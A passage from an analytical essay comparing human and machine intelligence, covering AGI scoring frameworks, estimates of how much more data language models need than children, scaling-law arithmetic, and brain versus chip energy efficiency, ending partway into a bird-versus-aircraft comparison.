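If breadth is what matters, one could measure it directly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that equals an educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It scores ten equally weighted broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

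A narrow system can't score high on this scale, however well it does its task. A perfect calculator would earn part of the 10% for mathematics and nothing else. The scale also gives little weight to efficiency. Speed counts for a tenth of the total, but it means how quickly a system performs simple tasks, not how much practice it needed. Energy use isn't counted. Two systems with the same abilities get the same score even if one needed a thousand times as much training data.

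The test measures data efficiency indirectly, through memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes the profile that Hendrycks and colleagues found as "jagged", with great strength in knowledge-dense areas and a critical weakness in storing long-term memories. A model that needs another round of training to retain a new fact permanently does badly on the memory part of the test, for a reason close to Patel's complaint.

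The ten abilities and their equal weights are somewhat arbitrary. Psychologists derived the list from how scores vary among people, so it may divide machine abilities in the wrong places. Tests designed for people can also leave out abilities that anyone who passes them has, but a machine that passes may lack.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* rates performance and generality separately rather than combining them into one score. According to Aguilera Briones's summary, the framework placed leading language models at "Emerging AGI", the first level, and no public system had reached "Competent AGI", which is closer to what most people mean by AGI. Its idea of generality includes the ability to learn new skills, but it sets no limit on how much data or energy the learning may take. Aguilera Briones says that this framework, the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet's measure of learning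 efficiency assess three different quantities.

Ilić and Gignac use the term differently. Psychologists find a general factor among people at every level of ability, so they treat general intelligence as a pattern of correlations among test scores rather than a level that someone reaches. By that definition, language models already show something like general intelligence, even the weak ones. But the pattern exists only across many systems, so it can't show whether any one of them is general or how far it still has to go.

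Even if a score based on breadth is wrong, its breakdown by ability is useful because it shows where a system is weak, which the total hides. A system with full marks for everything except storing long-term memories would score 90%, but it would remember nothing from the day before.

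## How much less data people need than machines

Published estimates disagree on whether people or models get more data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than current models. Knoche calculates that a 12-year-old has received more information through their eyes than the largest openly documented set of training text contains. The two use many of the same facts and differ mostly over what to count as data.

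### Counting words

The figure of 100 million words by age 12 is less certain than it looks, although studies such as *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), on how small language models learn grammar, rely on it. It is based on Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), who estimated that children up to age four hear only a few million adult words a year. According to Knoche, extending that rate to age 12 gives tens of millions. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest in training models on child-sized amounts of text, rounded this up to 100 million. Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour comes to about 200 million by adulthood.

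On the machine side, Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 75,000 times 200 million words. The earlier ratio of 400,000 sets Knoche's largest corpus, at 40 trillion tokens, against 100 million words, and a child who met only 40 million would push it to a million. (A word usually makes slightly more than one token, so all of these are a little too high.)

Some published estimates of the gap are much too low. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts children's language input three to four orders of magnitude (1,000 to 10,000 times) below that of conventional models, but its own example of 15 trillion tokens against 100 million words gives a ratio of 150,000. Knoche's "roughly four orders of magnitude" is also inconsistent with the 40 trillion tokens in his appendix.

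A bigger problem is that these ratios compare learners with different abilities. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens can discuss case law in several languages, which a 12-year-old can't. Nobody has shown that it would need that much data just to match the child.

### Adding the senses

A child also sees, hears and touches things. In slides from 2024, LeCun multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours, and got about 1.15 million gigabytes of visual data by age four. A language model trained on ten trillion tokens, at 2 bytes each, receives 20,000 gigabytes, so by this estimate the four-year-old has received 57 times as much data. On the same assumptions, a 12-year-old has received about 170 times as much as the model.

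Knoche corrects three of the inputs. Koch and colleagues (2006) measured signals from the retinas of guinea pigs viewing natural scenes, and estimated from them that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second through its million fibres. That is 10 bits per fibre, where LeCun had assumed 80. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, so Knoche credits the second with only 20% more information. And training texts have grown to 40 trillion tokens. The sums then run as follows:

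- Vision to age 12: 12 million bits a second × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.
- Text as stored: 40 trillion tokens × 16 bits = 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child gets about 4 times as much.
- Text as information: 40 trillion tokens × 4 bits = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child gets about 15 times as much.

The last line uses fewer bits per token because English is predictable enough for a good compression program to store it in far less space. Visual experience is predictable too. The retina removes some of the repetition from one moment to the next, but a child who spends an hour in the same bedroom still learns little from most of what reaches the optic nerve. Knoche acknowledges that he hasn't corrected for this, so 15 is more likely to be too high than too low.

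Patel also counts sensory input, and estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens in total by adulthood. At 100 billion, a model with a 40-trillion-token corpus still gets 400 times as much data as the person. Knoche estimates that a child gets 15 times as much data as the model, so the two comparisons differ by a factor of about 6,000, though they cover much the same experience.

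Patel and Knoche disagree partly because they measure data in different units. Patel's 100 billion tokens work out to about 260 per waking second, while Knoche calculates that the retina sends 12 million bits per second. Knoche's main text says a child's sensory stream would plausibly match a frontier corpus even if we counted it in a multimodal model's tokens, but his appendix counts only bits and doesn't explain how to convert them to tokens. Bits seem the worse unit, because television static contains many of them and teaches nothing. But tokens can leave out useful information, since they keep only the detail that a model's designers thought worth keeping.

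### People who grow up without sight or hearing

Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, and more than 99.5% is visual or auditory, though he says he didn't double-check and that the right way to calculate it is controversial. Yet people who are blind from birth, and people who are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent and competent as anyone else, except at things that directly require the missing senses. Byrnes takes this as a reason not to attribute human intelligence to the amount of sensory data people receive.

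Patel makes the same argument, and adds that deaf people who rely on sign language and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words but are still fully general intelligences. He gives no figure for how many words they do take in, and a deaf child in a signing family may see about as much language as a hearing child hears. The argument is stronger for deaf children who were exposed to little language early on, but one would also have to ask how they fared.

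How much losing sight or hearing changes the ratio depends on how much data the remaining senses carry. Knoche estimates that a child receives 15 times as much data as the model. With Byrnes's percentages, a blind child would receive at least 7 times less than the model, and a deafblind child 13 times less. But Knoche guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own body might together carry about as much as vision, in which case a blind child would still receive 15 times as much as the model. These two guesses about the other senses differ by a factor of about 100.

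Either way, removing a huge share of a person's sensory data doesn't reduce their general intelligence in proportion, so the quantity of data can't be what matters most. Experience outside language may still be necessary. A blind child still learns by touch that objects persist, fall and block each other, and may need only a small part of the available data to do so. Byrnes also points out that a consistent count would have to include the pictures and video that frontier models train on. Knoche's and Patel's calculations both omit them.

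### What evolution can have passed on

Patel argues that the genome is too small for evolution to have done most of a child's learning. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, only 1 to 2% of which codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. His figure is too high, because the genome has 3 billion base pairs and each needs only two bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes in total. The brain has 100 trillion connections, so that is one bit for every 17,000 of them, too little to store a trained network connection by connection.

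The genome can still store compact instructions for growing the inborn circuits to which The Transmitter attributes the brain's data efficiency. A spider, for example, needs no examples to spin a web. Patel's position is compatible with this, since he thinks evolution probably found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, the quantities that learning tries to reduce. Knoche suggests that inborn drives such as curiosity also help people learn more from experience, and notes that similar rewards for novelty helped programs play games in which points are rare.

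It is hard to put a number on what evolution adds to a child's training data. Counting every ancestor's life as data makes people look like extremely inefficient learners, even though almost nothing from those lives reached the child. Counting only the 6 billion bits the child inherited adds very little to the total, but it ignores the hundreds of millions of years of selection that went into choosing those bits. Models' token counts also leave out the vast number of experiments that led researchers to today's network designs.

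### Taking priors away and putting them in

Experiments can measure the effect of starting knowledge more directly. Dubey and colleagues hid every familiar cue in their platform game at once. They also hid the cues separately, with a new group of 120 players for each version.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
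| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background hides what can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All of these cues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In this game, knowing what a key or a ladder is mattered less than expecting distinct objects to be worth investigating and things that look alike to behave alike. Infants also acquire these more basic expectations earlier. They have a primitive notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but recognise individual objects quickly and reliably only at 18 to 24 months. So the most useful priors in this game were ones that people get from evolution or their first months of life, long before they have heard many words.

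The learning program that Dubey and colleagues tested on a smaller game had almost no such knowledge to lose, and most of the changes made no difference to it. But it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because visual similarity is an assumption built into its type of network.

In the smaller game, people were about 1,300 times as efficient as that program. If hiding every cue slowed them elevenfold there too, they would still be about 120 times as efficient. The elevenfold figure is rough because it comes from a different game, and it may understate the effect, since many players of the hardest version gave up and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them. The players also still knew a good deal, including that things fall downwards and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When Dubey and colleagues rotated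 the game or reversed the keys, average times rose to about three minutes.

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave a program called EMPA built-in knowledge of games. EMPA receives a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. It assumes that a game consists of kinds of objects, rules for what happens when two kinds touch, and conditions for winning and losing. These assumptions still allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games with only ten kinds of object. EMPA looks for the description of the game that best explains what has happened so far, tries to bring together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, and plans by simulating the most likely game.

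They compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, and measured efficiency as

(levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ moves taken)

so that a player who wins four of five levels in 1,000 moves scores 0.0032. EMPA came within a factor of ten of people, in one direction or the other, on 79 of the 90 games. The Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less on 22.

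Commenters on Knoche's essay disagreed about what EMPA implies. One argued that if a fairly ordinary learning method matches people once it has good priors, much of the human advantage must lie in the priors. Another objected that EMPA isn't a deep-learning system and so is no evidence about deep learning. The first argument is mostly right, but "priors" has a broad meaning here. EMPA failed badly on many games when Tsividis and colleagues replaced its curiosity with random exploration, so its advantage came partly from how it explores and plans. Byrnes or Sutskever would count that as part of a better learning algorithm.

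### How much a larger network could save

The brain also has many more connections than a model has weights. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, from which Patel calculated how little extra size could save, is usually called the Chinchilla formula after a model they trained:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, the number of weights times the number of training tokens, so with a fixed budget, a network that is 1% larger has to make do with about 1% less data. At the best split, a small shift either way makes no difference to the error, which requires

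α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two terms add up to (1 + β/α) times the data term. An infinitely large network has no size term. Its data term can grow to (1 + β/α) times the old value before the error is back where it started, and because that term changes only with D^β, the network can manage with less data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of dots in a published chart and found that the original formula fitted them poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Its exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, give a factor of about 7. Patel's "factor of ~10" is close enough, and far smaller than the gap of 400,000.

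Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion connections with about 5 trillion weights in a frontier model. By the same formula, a network 20 times larger would still need a fifth to a quarter as much data.

As with the networks in cars, enlarging a model saves much more data if the model was too small for its data. Many language models are, because small ones are cheaper to run. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 has 8 billion weights, and Meta trained that family on about 15 trillion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues' numbers imply that an infinitely large network would reach the same error with about 90 billion tokens, roughly 170 times fewer. That is still about 900 times the number of words a 12-year-old has encountered.

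There are good reasons to doubt all of these figures when they are applied to brains. The formula comes from models trained on at least several billion tokens of text, and it is least accurate when there is little text relative to the size of the network. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the errors were far higher than the formula predicted. All five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per weight, and a child has far less text than that relative to brain size, at about one word per million connections.

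The form of the formula is also uncertain. It adds separate terms for size and data, which is why even an infinitely large model can reduce the data needed only by a fixed factor. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which size and data interact, which usually predicts the results of larger runs better. In one of the paper's hardest tests, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times as large. The training method matters as well. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that with settings suited to scarce data, the exponent for model size was 1.02, compared with 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula.

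It also isn't clear that a connection in the brain is equivalent to one weight. Knoche cites research in which imitating a single cortical nerve cell took an artificial network of five to eight layers, although much of that complexity may contribute nothing useful. The error in the formula measures how badly a model predicts the next token, a task at which Knoche says models were already better than people in 2022. Children never reach that error, so they can't be described as reaching it with less data.

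Byrnes rejects the account of the brain as an enormous language model, though he concedes that it is coherent. His reasons include that the small-scale circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer and that people keep learning throughout their lives.

### Models that read as much as a child

BabyLM avoids much of this arithmetic by limiting how much text a model may train on. The limit is 100 million words in its main English contest and 10 million in a smaller one.

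*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, a test in which the model has to pick the grammatical sentence in a pair such as "the keys are" and "the keys is". The Llama model was trained on roughly 150,000 times as much text, so almost none of the extra text was necessary for this skill.

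The BabyLM models lagged in other abilities. On a set of language-understanding tasks, they did worse than both the Llama model and people, even after extra training on each task. They also couldn't reliably learn a new task from examples in the prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the circuits for this ability develop only after a model has seen 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 25 to 50 times the number of words a 12-year-old has encountered. Progress had also slowed, as no new entry in the 100-million-word contest beat the previous year's winning method.

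The 2026 results are similarly uneven. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the leaderboard for the 10-million-word contest as of 8 September. A model that an AI research system developed on its own came first with 42.25 points out of 100, and the best entries from other teams scored between 40.67 and 41.80. Leading models chose the grammatical sentence 67 to 73% of the time. They scored 36 to 41 on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5. They got 17 to 29% right on questions that required tracking where objects were after several moves, where guessing would give 20% if there were five answer choices, as there were the year before.

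Ten times as much text helps only a little with knowledge of the world. The model described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) scored 59.5% on a world-knowledge test where guessing gives 50%, the highest score in the 100-million-word contest at the time. A 12-year-old would presumably find such questions easy, but has also lived in the world they are about.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) question even the grammar result. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, they review this line of work and conclude that models trained on child-like text generally don't reach human level on tests of syntax. They also argue that the contest's rules favour the models. Since 2025, the rules have allowed ten passes through the text, so a model can take in a billion words, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers justified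 repetition by saying that people can return to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues find no support for that assumption in the organisers' papers.

The training text is often not much like what children hear. Only about 10% of the 2024 winner's text was speech addressed to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a much larger model. That model had learned from far more than 100 million words, so the winner may have indirectly learned from some of that extra data.

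Wilcox et al. (2025) reasonably conclude from the first contest that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, but don't yet do so in a way that is plausible for humans. The 2026 tests support this conclusion. Models learn words in an order that has little to do with the order in which children learn them, and for the official baseline in the 100-million-word contest the two orders were negatively related.

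### Scarce text with plenty of computing

BabyLM's limit on repetition rules out one obvious way to get more from a small amount of text, which is to use far more computing to train on it. Several groups have tried this since 2025, because each year the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% while the computing developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold.

Simply repeating the training text soon stops helping. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reviews evidence that the gains fall off quickly after the four passes Knoche mentions. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), predictions on unseen text were best after about 9 to 14 passes, then got worse as the models began to memorise their training text.

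Kim and colleagues delayed this with much stronger weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small during training and discourages memorising. Their largest models, trained on 200 million tokens, needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. Each model seems to learn different patterns from the same text, so three medium-sized models together outperformed the best result predicted for a single model of any size. Extrapolating to unlimited computing, they estimated that all their methods combined could match ordinary training with 5.17 times less data.

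Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further in *q0*, using only 100 million tokens, about a childhood's worth of words. They repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate so that the model settled into one solution after another, and saved a copy each time. Each new copy learned partly from the predictions of the one before it. Finally, they worked out how much weight to give each copy and averaged the predictions. After 960 passes through the text, the combined copies predicted unseen text as well as an ordinary training run would with about 12.9 times as much data. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, they did as well as ordinary training would with about 16 times as much.

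That is a large improvement, but it required 96 billion token presentations, about 74 times as many as the ordinary run would need. Byrnes's argument about AlphaZero's imagined games implies that a comparison with people should count all of those presentations. The resulting system also answered only 49% of a set of easy school science questions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing.

Other savings may add to these. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) finds that rewording scarce documents improves predictions beyond what averaging an unlimited number of models could achieve. But nearly all this evidence comes from small experiments. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) covers models of up to 1.5 billion weights and 3 billion tokens, and notes that reaching the best possible result can take impractically long because many training steps must run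 in sequence. Kim and colleagues predict that their savings will persist with more data, but nobody has tested this at anything like 40 trillion tokens.

### The range that is left

The table below shows how many times more data the machine uses than the person, starting from a corpus of 40 trillion tokens. The ratio is then divided by 13 to account for Mandal and colleagues' training methods, and again by 8.5 to account for an unlimited number of weights.

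| What counts as the person's data | No correction | Better training | Better training and unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words by age 12 (100 million) | 400,000 | 31,000 | 3,600 |
| All the senses by adulthood (100 billion tokens) | 400 | 31 | 4 |

The last column probably overcorrects by counting some of the saving from size twice, since Mandal and colleagues' network was already very large for the amount of text it was trained on. If we measure sensory data in bits from the retina, the gap disappears before any correction, but evidence from blind people makes that measure hard to defend.

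The remaining gap could be anywhere from about fourfold to about 30,000-fold, and most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much experience outside language contributes to a child's later abilities. Evidence from blind and deafblind people supports the upper row, though less decisively than Patel suggests, because blind and deafblind people still learn a great deal by touch. Dubey and colleagues' results support the lower row, because the expectations that helped players most were ones infants have before they can speak.

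Both rows still count the text a machine uses to learn things no 12-year-old knows. The ratios are smaller when researchers hold the skill fixed. To learn to choose the grammatical sentence, a machine needs about as many words as a child, or ten times as many if repetitions count. To become able to learn from examples in a prompt, it seems to need at least 25 to 50 times as many words as a child. There is no such figure yet for everyday knowledge of the physical world, because no model trained on only as many words as a child encounters has come close to learning it. None of this affects Patel's argument about the cost of each additional skill, which covers only what comes after pretraining.

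## Whether brains and machines can be compared on energy

Mandal and colleagues' method saves data but wastes electricity, so the size of the data gap doesn't settle how large the energy gap is.

Arguments about energy usually start from the brain's power draw of 20 watts. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* puts this at less than a millionth of what the world's largest supercomputer draws, and adds that the supercomputer still doesn't approximate human intelligence. But watts measure the rate of energy use, so the energy needed for a task also depends on how long the task takes. A 20-watt brain that spends an hour on a problem uses 20 watt-hours (Wh), while a 700-watt chip that solves the same problem in ten seconds uses about 2 Wh.

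A data centre also serves many people at once. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) mentions a Meta data centre whose first phase should draw 1.7 gigawatts by early 2028, as much as 85 million brains. If it were answering 85 million people at the same time, it would use as much power per person as one brain.

### An upbringing and a training run

Energy totals are easier to compare than power. Over 18 years, a 20-watt brain uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours (MWh):

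20 watts × 24 hours × 365.25 days × 18 years ≈ 3.2 million Wh

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) to train Grok 4, a language model released in July 2025. Epoch started from 246 million hours of work by H100 chips, which draw up to 700 watts each. It roughly doubled the result to account for other equipment such as network switches, added a fifth for cooling and power conversion, and then took off a quarter because chips rarely draw their maximum. The total equals about 98,000 upbringings at roughly 3.2 MWh each.

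The chip-hours are partly guesswork, because xAI's public statements were vague. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that developers of several recent frontier models have not disclosed their energy use. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates only 83 GWh for a typical frontier run this year, but it assumes 10¹² operations per joule, which is near what a chip achieves at full speed with no energy used for cooling or networking. Smaller models need far less. Pretraining the first version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, took about 5 GWh, or 1,600 upbringings, according to its developers' estimate in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which counts only the chip modules.

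The comparison depends just as much on what counts as the energy used to raise a person. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). According to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman argues AI training is energy-efficient*, he was objecting to comparisons between training a model and one person answering one question, and he wanted the human total to include 20 years of food. His objection is fair, and the total could also include the energy used to heat children's homes and schools.

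| Energy counted for the person | Over 18 years | Upbringings per Grok 4 training run |
|---|---|---|
| Brain alone, at 20 watts | 3.2 MWh | 98,000 |
| Whole body, at about 100 watts | 16 MWh | 20,000 |
| An average American's share of national energy use | 1,460 MWh | 210 |

The last row understates the machine's relative energy use, because the American figure counts fuel while the Grok figure counts electricity, and each unit of electricity takes two or more units of fuel to generate. Even so, the ratio changes by a factor of several hundred without any change in the brain or the model.

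Dividing the training energy by the number of users changes the comparison again. With a million users, Grok 4's training comes to 310 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per user, which a brain uses in about 21 months. With a billion users, roughly the number who used ChatGPT each week in June 2026, it would come to 310 Wh per user, which a brain uses in 15 and a half hours. Ostrovsky adds that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at the three companies for which Epoch AI has estimates. At that share, including the rest would raise the 15 and a half hours to at least two and a half days.

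Dividing a model's training energy by its number of users helps in judging whether the model is a sensible use of electricity. The result is less useful for judging how efficiently the model learned, because adding a million users doesn't make the training any more efficient. Comparing the result with the energy used by a person also assumes that the share of the model received by someone who asks for a recipe once a week is comparable to a whole person.

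The undivided figure has a different problem as evidence about intelligence, because much of it results from the data gap. A model of the same size that learned from a hundredth of the text in one pass would use about a hundredth of the energy. The figures of 400,000 times the words and 98,000 times the energy are therefore not two independent signs that something is missing.

### Forty-three seconds of brain

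Using a trained model takes much less energy than training it. In August 2025 Google published a figure of 0.24 Wh for its median Gemini text prompt. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) cites it alongside Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. Google's figure is 864 joules, which a 20-watt brain uses in 43 seconds.

A person typing 40 words a minute would produce about 29 words in that time. Typing a 300-word answer would take seven and a half minutes and 2.5 Wh of brain energy, ten times as much as Gemini used. A laptop drawing 30 watts would use another 3.75 Wh while the person typed. For this kind of task, then, the machine already seems to use less energy than the brain, provided its answer is as good.

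This comparison has limits. The brain runs day and night, so it would have used most of those 2.5 Wh anyway, whereas Google's servers do extra work for every prompt. A median is also a poor guide to long jobs. Epoch AI, which put a typical ChatGPT query at 0.3 Wh, warned that long inputs and reasoning models could take substantially more, and agents that write software use even more. Ostrovsky's figure for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is higher, at 0.6 Wh, or 108 seconds of brain activity, because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

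Answering prompts can use as much energy as training when enough people use a model. Matching the energy of training Grok 4 would take 1.3 trillion prompts at 0.24 Wh each, which a billion people sending five a day would reach in under nine months. This is why *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* calls training the most energy-intensive single event in a model's life without calling it the largest use of energy overall.

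In research, the energy used for thinking may matter less than the energy used for experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, a full run of 40 hours on a 700-watt chip would use 28 kWh, as much as a brain uses in 58 days. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt in about 17 hours on average, which would have saved 16 kWh compared with the full run, or as much as a brain uses in 33 days. Jaffe and Sherburn did not report how much energy the model's own reasoning used, so the net saving is unknown. But running fewer experiments can easily save more energy than the brain saves by using so little power.

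### Operations per joule

Engineers often try to avoid these accounting problems by comparing hardware directly, in operations per joule. This requires knowing how many operations a brain performs, or at least how many a computer would need to do the same work.

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, reviewed the question in 2020 in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods estimates the answer by multiplying three quantities. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce what matters about each signal. The product ranges from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

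Now take a 700-watt chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second:

- The chip does 10¹⁵ ÷ 700 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule.
- At the low end, the brain does 10¹³ ÷ 20 = 5 × 10¹¹, so the chip is about 3 times more efficient.
- At the high end, the brain does 10¹⁷ ÷ 20 = 5 × 10¹⁵, so the chip is about 3,500 times less efficient.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough, the brain is 35 times as energy-efficient as the chip. Adding Epoch AI's allowances for cooling and other equipment would multiply the chip's energy use by about 2.4 in each case, leaving it barely ahead of the brain at the low end.

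So the ratio could lie anywhere in a range spanning a factor of 10,000, and we don't know whether it is above or below 1. Better measurements of the brain might narrow the range, but the biggest uncertainty is conceptual. The number of operations a signal is equivalent to depends on how much of a cell's chemistry contributes to thinking and how much just keeps the cell alive. Stiefel and Coggan's ratio of 900 million came from simulating cells in great detail, which assumes that nearly all of their chemistry contributes to thinking. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, also co-written by Coggan, says that we may not know the brain's efficiency until someone defines a biological equivalent of a computer operation, and that this will be hard because nerve cells are analogue devices.

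One can also count messages instead of operations. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* does this, on the grounds that signals between cells are easier to count than computations inside them and that much of what large computers do is move data. TEPS (traversed edges per second) measures how many links in a network a machine can pass information along each second. AI Impacts estimated 18 to 640 trillion TEPS for the brain. The best computer in 2014, Sequoia, managed 23 trillion, so it was already within the brain's range or close to it. But Sequoia drew nearly 8 megawatts, so the brain's TEPS per watt would be 300,000 to 11 million times higher. The gap is partly due to Sequoia's age and partly because brains seem to be much better at moving information with little energy than at anything resembling arithmetic.

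### Where the brain saves energy

Neuroscientists have a reasonably good explanation of how the brain uses so little energy. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* first describes what the brain uses energy for. Nerve cells must constantly pump sodium out and potassium in to stay ready to fire. Each pulse also takes energy, and synapses are among the largest users. An animal that chronically uses more energy than it eats will die, so evolution has favoured brains that send few signals.

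In the brain areas responsible for memory and decisions, most cells are silent most of the time. Cells communicate in short bursts or by firing together, which may carry more information than the same number of isolated pulses. A background of weak input keeps them close to firing, so a small but important signal can make them fire. The brain also stops responding to sights and sounds that keep repeating, which saves the work of processing them.

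Energy use also depends on how neurons are connected. If 1,000 artificial neurons all connect to one another, there are about a million connections, and doubling the neurons gives about four million. Energy use on chips designed for such dense calculations therefore grows with the square of the number of neurons. In the brain's cognitive areas, each cell gets input from about 10,000 others regardless of the total number of cells, so doubling the cells only doubles the connections and the energy use.

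These are facts about how the brain represents and moves information, and engineers can copy some of them without making a machine any better at learning. Many large language models already use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and brain-inspired chips take this idea further. One part of the account does concern learning. Animals often learn from a single experience because they can tell which experiences matter, while a neural network's training usually treats every example as equally important. Identifying the important examples would save energy only by reducing the amount of data a network needs.

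### Whether the brain is near the physical limit

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher and engineer, argued in 2022 that the brain is close to the practical physical limit of energy efficiency. If he is right, the energy gap between brains and machines would matter for forecasting, though in a different way than people usually assume.

Cannell's argument, like Perrier's, starts from Landauer's minimum for the heat released by erasing a bit. A real device needs considerably more than this minimum to work reliably. Moving a bit along a wire also takes energy, in proportion to the distance, and in small devices this can exceed the energy used to compute with it. The most energy-efficient design therefore computes where it stores its memory. A synapse does this, since it both stores the strength of a connection and applies it. An ordinary processor has to bring each weight across the chip from memory.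 He put the brain's resulting advantage at roughly 10,000-fold, though graphics chips recover much of it by fetching a weight once and using it in many calculations.

He then argues that if the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it, and AI might quickly move far ahead of people. But if the brain is already near the limit, little room for improvement will remain once hardware matches it, and progress beyond human level should be slower.

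Cannell leaves open the possibility that general intelligence is near. He estimated that about 1,000 graphics chips could already run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network at the speed of a brain, using around a kilowatt per copy. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each copy costs about $880 a year, much less than a salary. He thought the missing ingredient was knowledge of the right algorithm, a view close to Byrnes's.

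Critics disputed both Cannell's physics and its relevance. One pointed out that an ordinary network cable carries data over 100 metres using less energy than his model of a wire seemed to allow. Others noted that designers can pump heat out of a small, dense computer and that laboratories already have superconducting chips, so engineers may not face the same limits as biology. Cannell replied that his model correctly predicts the electrical capacitance of real wires. The exchange did not settle the exact limit, but it showed that the answer depends heavily on what "practical" means.

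A more damaging objection is that a brain can run its algorithm with nearly perfect efficiency even if the algorithm itself is wasteful. Nerve cells are slow, so evolution could never have found a way to recognise images that takes a thousand sequential steps, even if that method needed far fewer operations in total. Computers don't have this restriction, and physical limits on wires and bits can't rule such methods out.

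Another critic asked whether the argument would also show that other animals' brains are near the physical limit on energy efficiency. It seems to, because their brains are made of the same kinds of cells and are under the same pressure to save energy. If so, a mouse's brain is about as close to the limit as a person's, yet a mouse is much less intelligent, so this kind of efficiency can't explain the difference in intelligence. The difference must come from the size and organisation of the brain.

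### Birds and aircraft

The critics who questioned the argument's relevance often compared brains with birds. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) provides numbers for this comparison, using two measures. The first is the distance a flyer travels per unit of energy. The second multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, to account for the work a heavy aircraft does in moving its own weight and its load.

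| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m per joule) | Distance per energy (metres per kilojoule) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Vickers Vimy | 0.17 | 0.038 |
| Gossamer Albatross (human-powered) | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |

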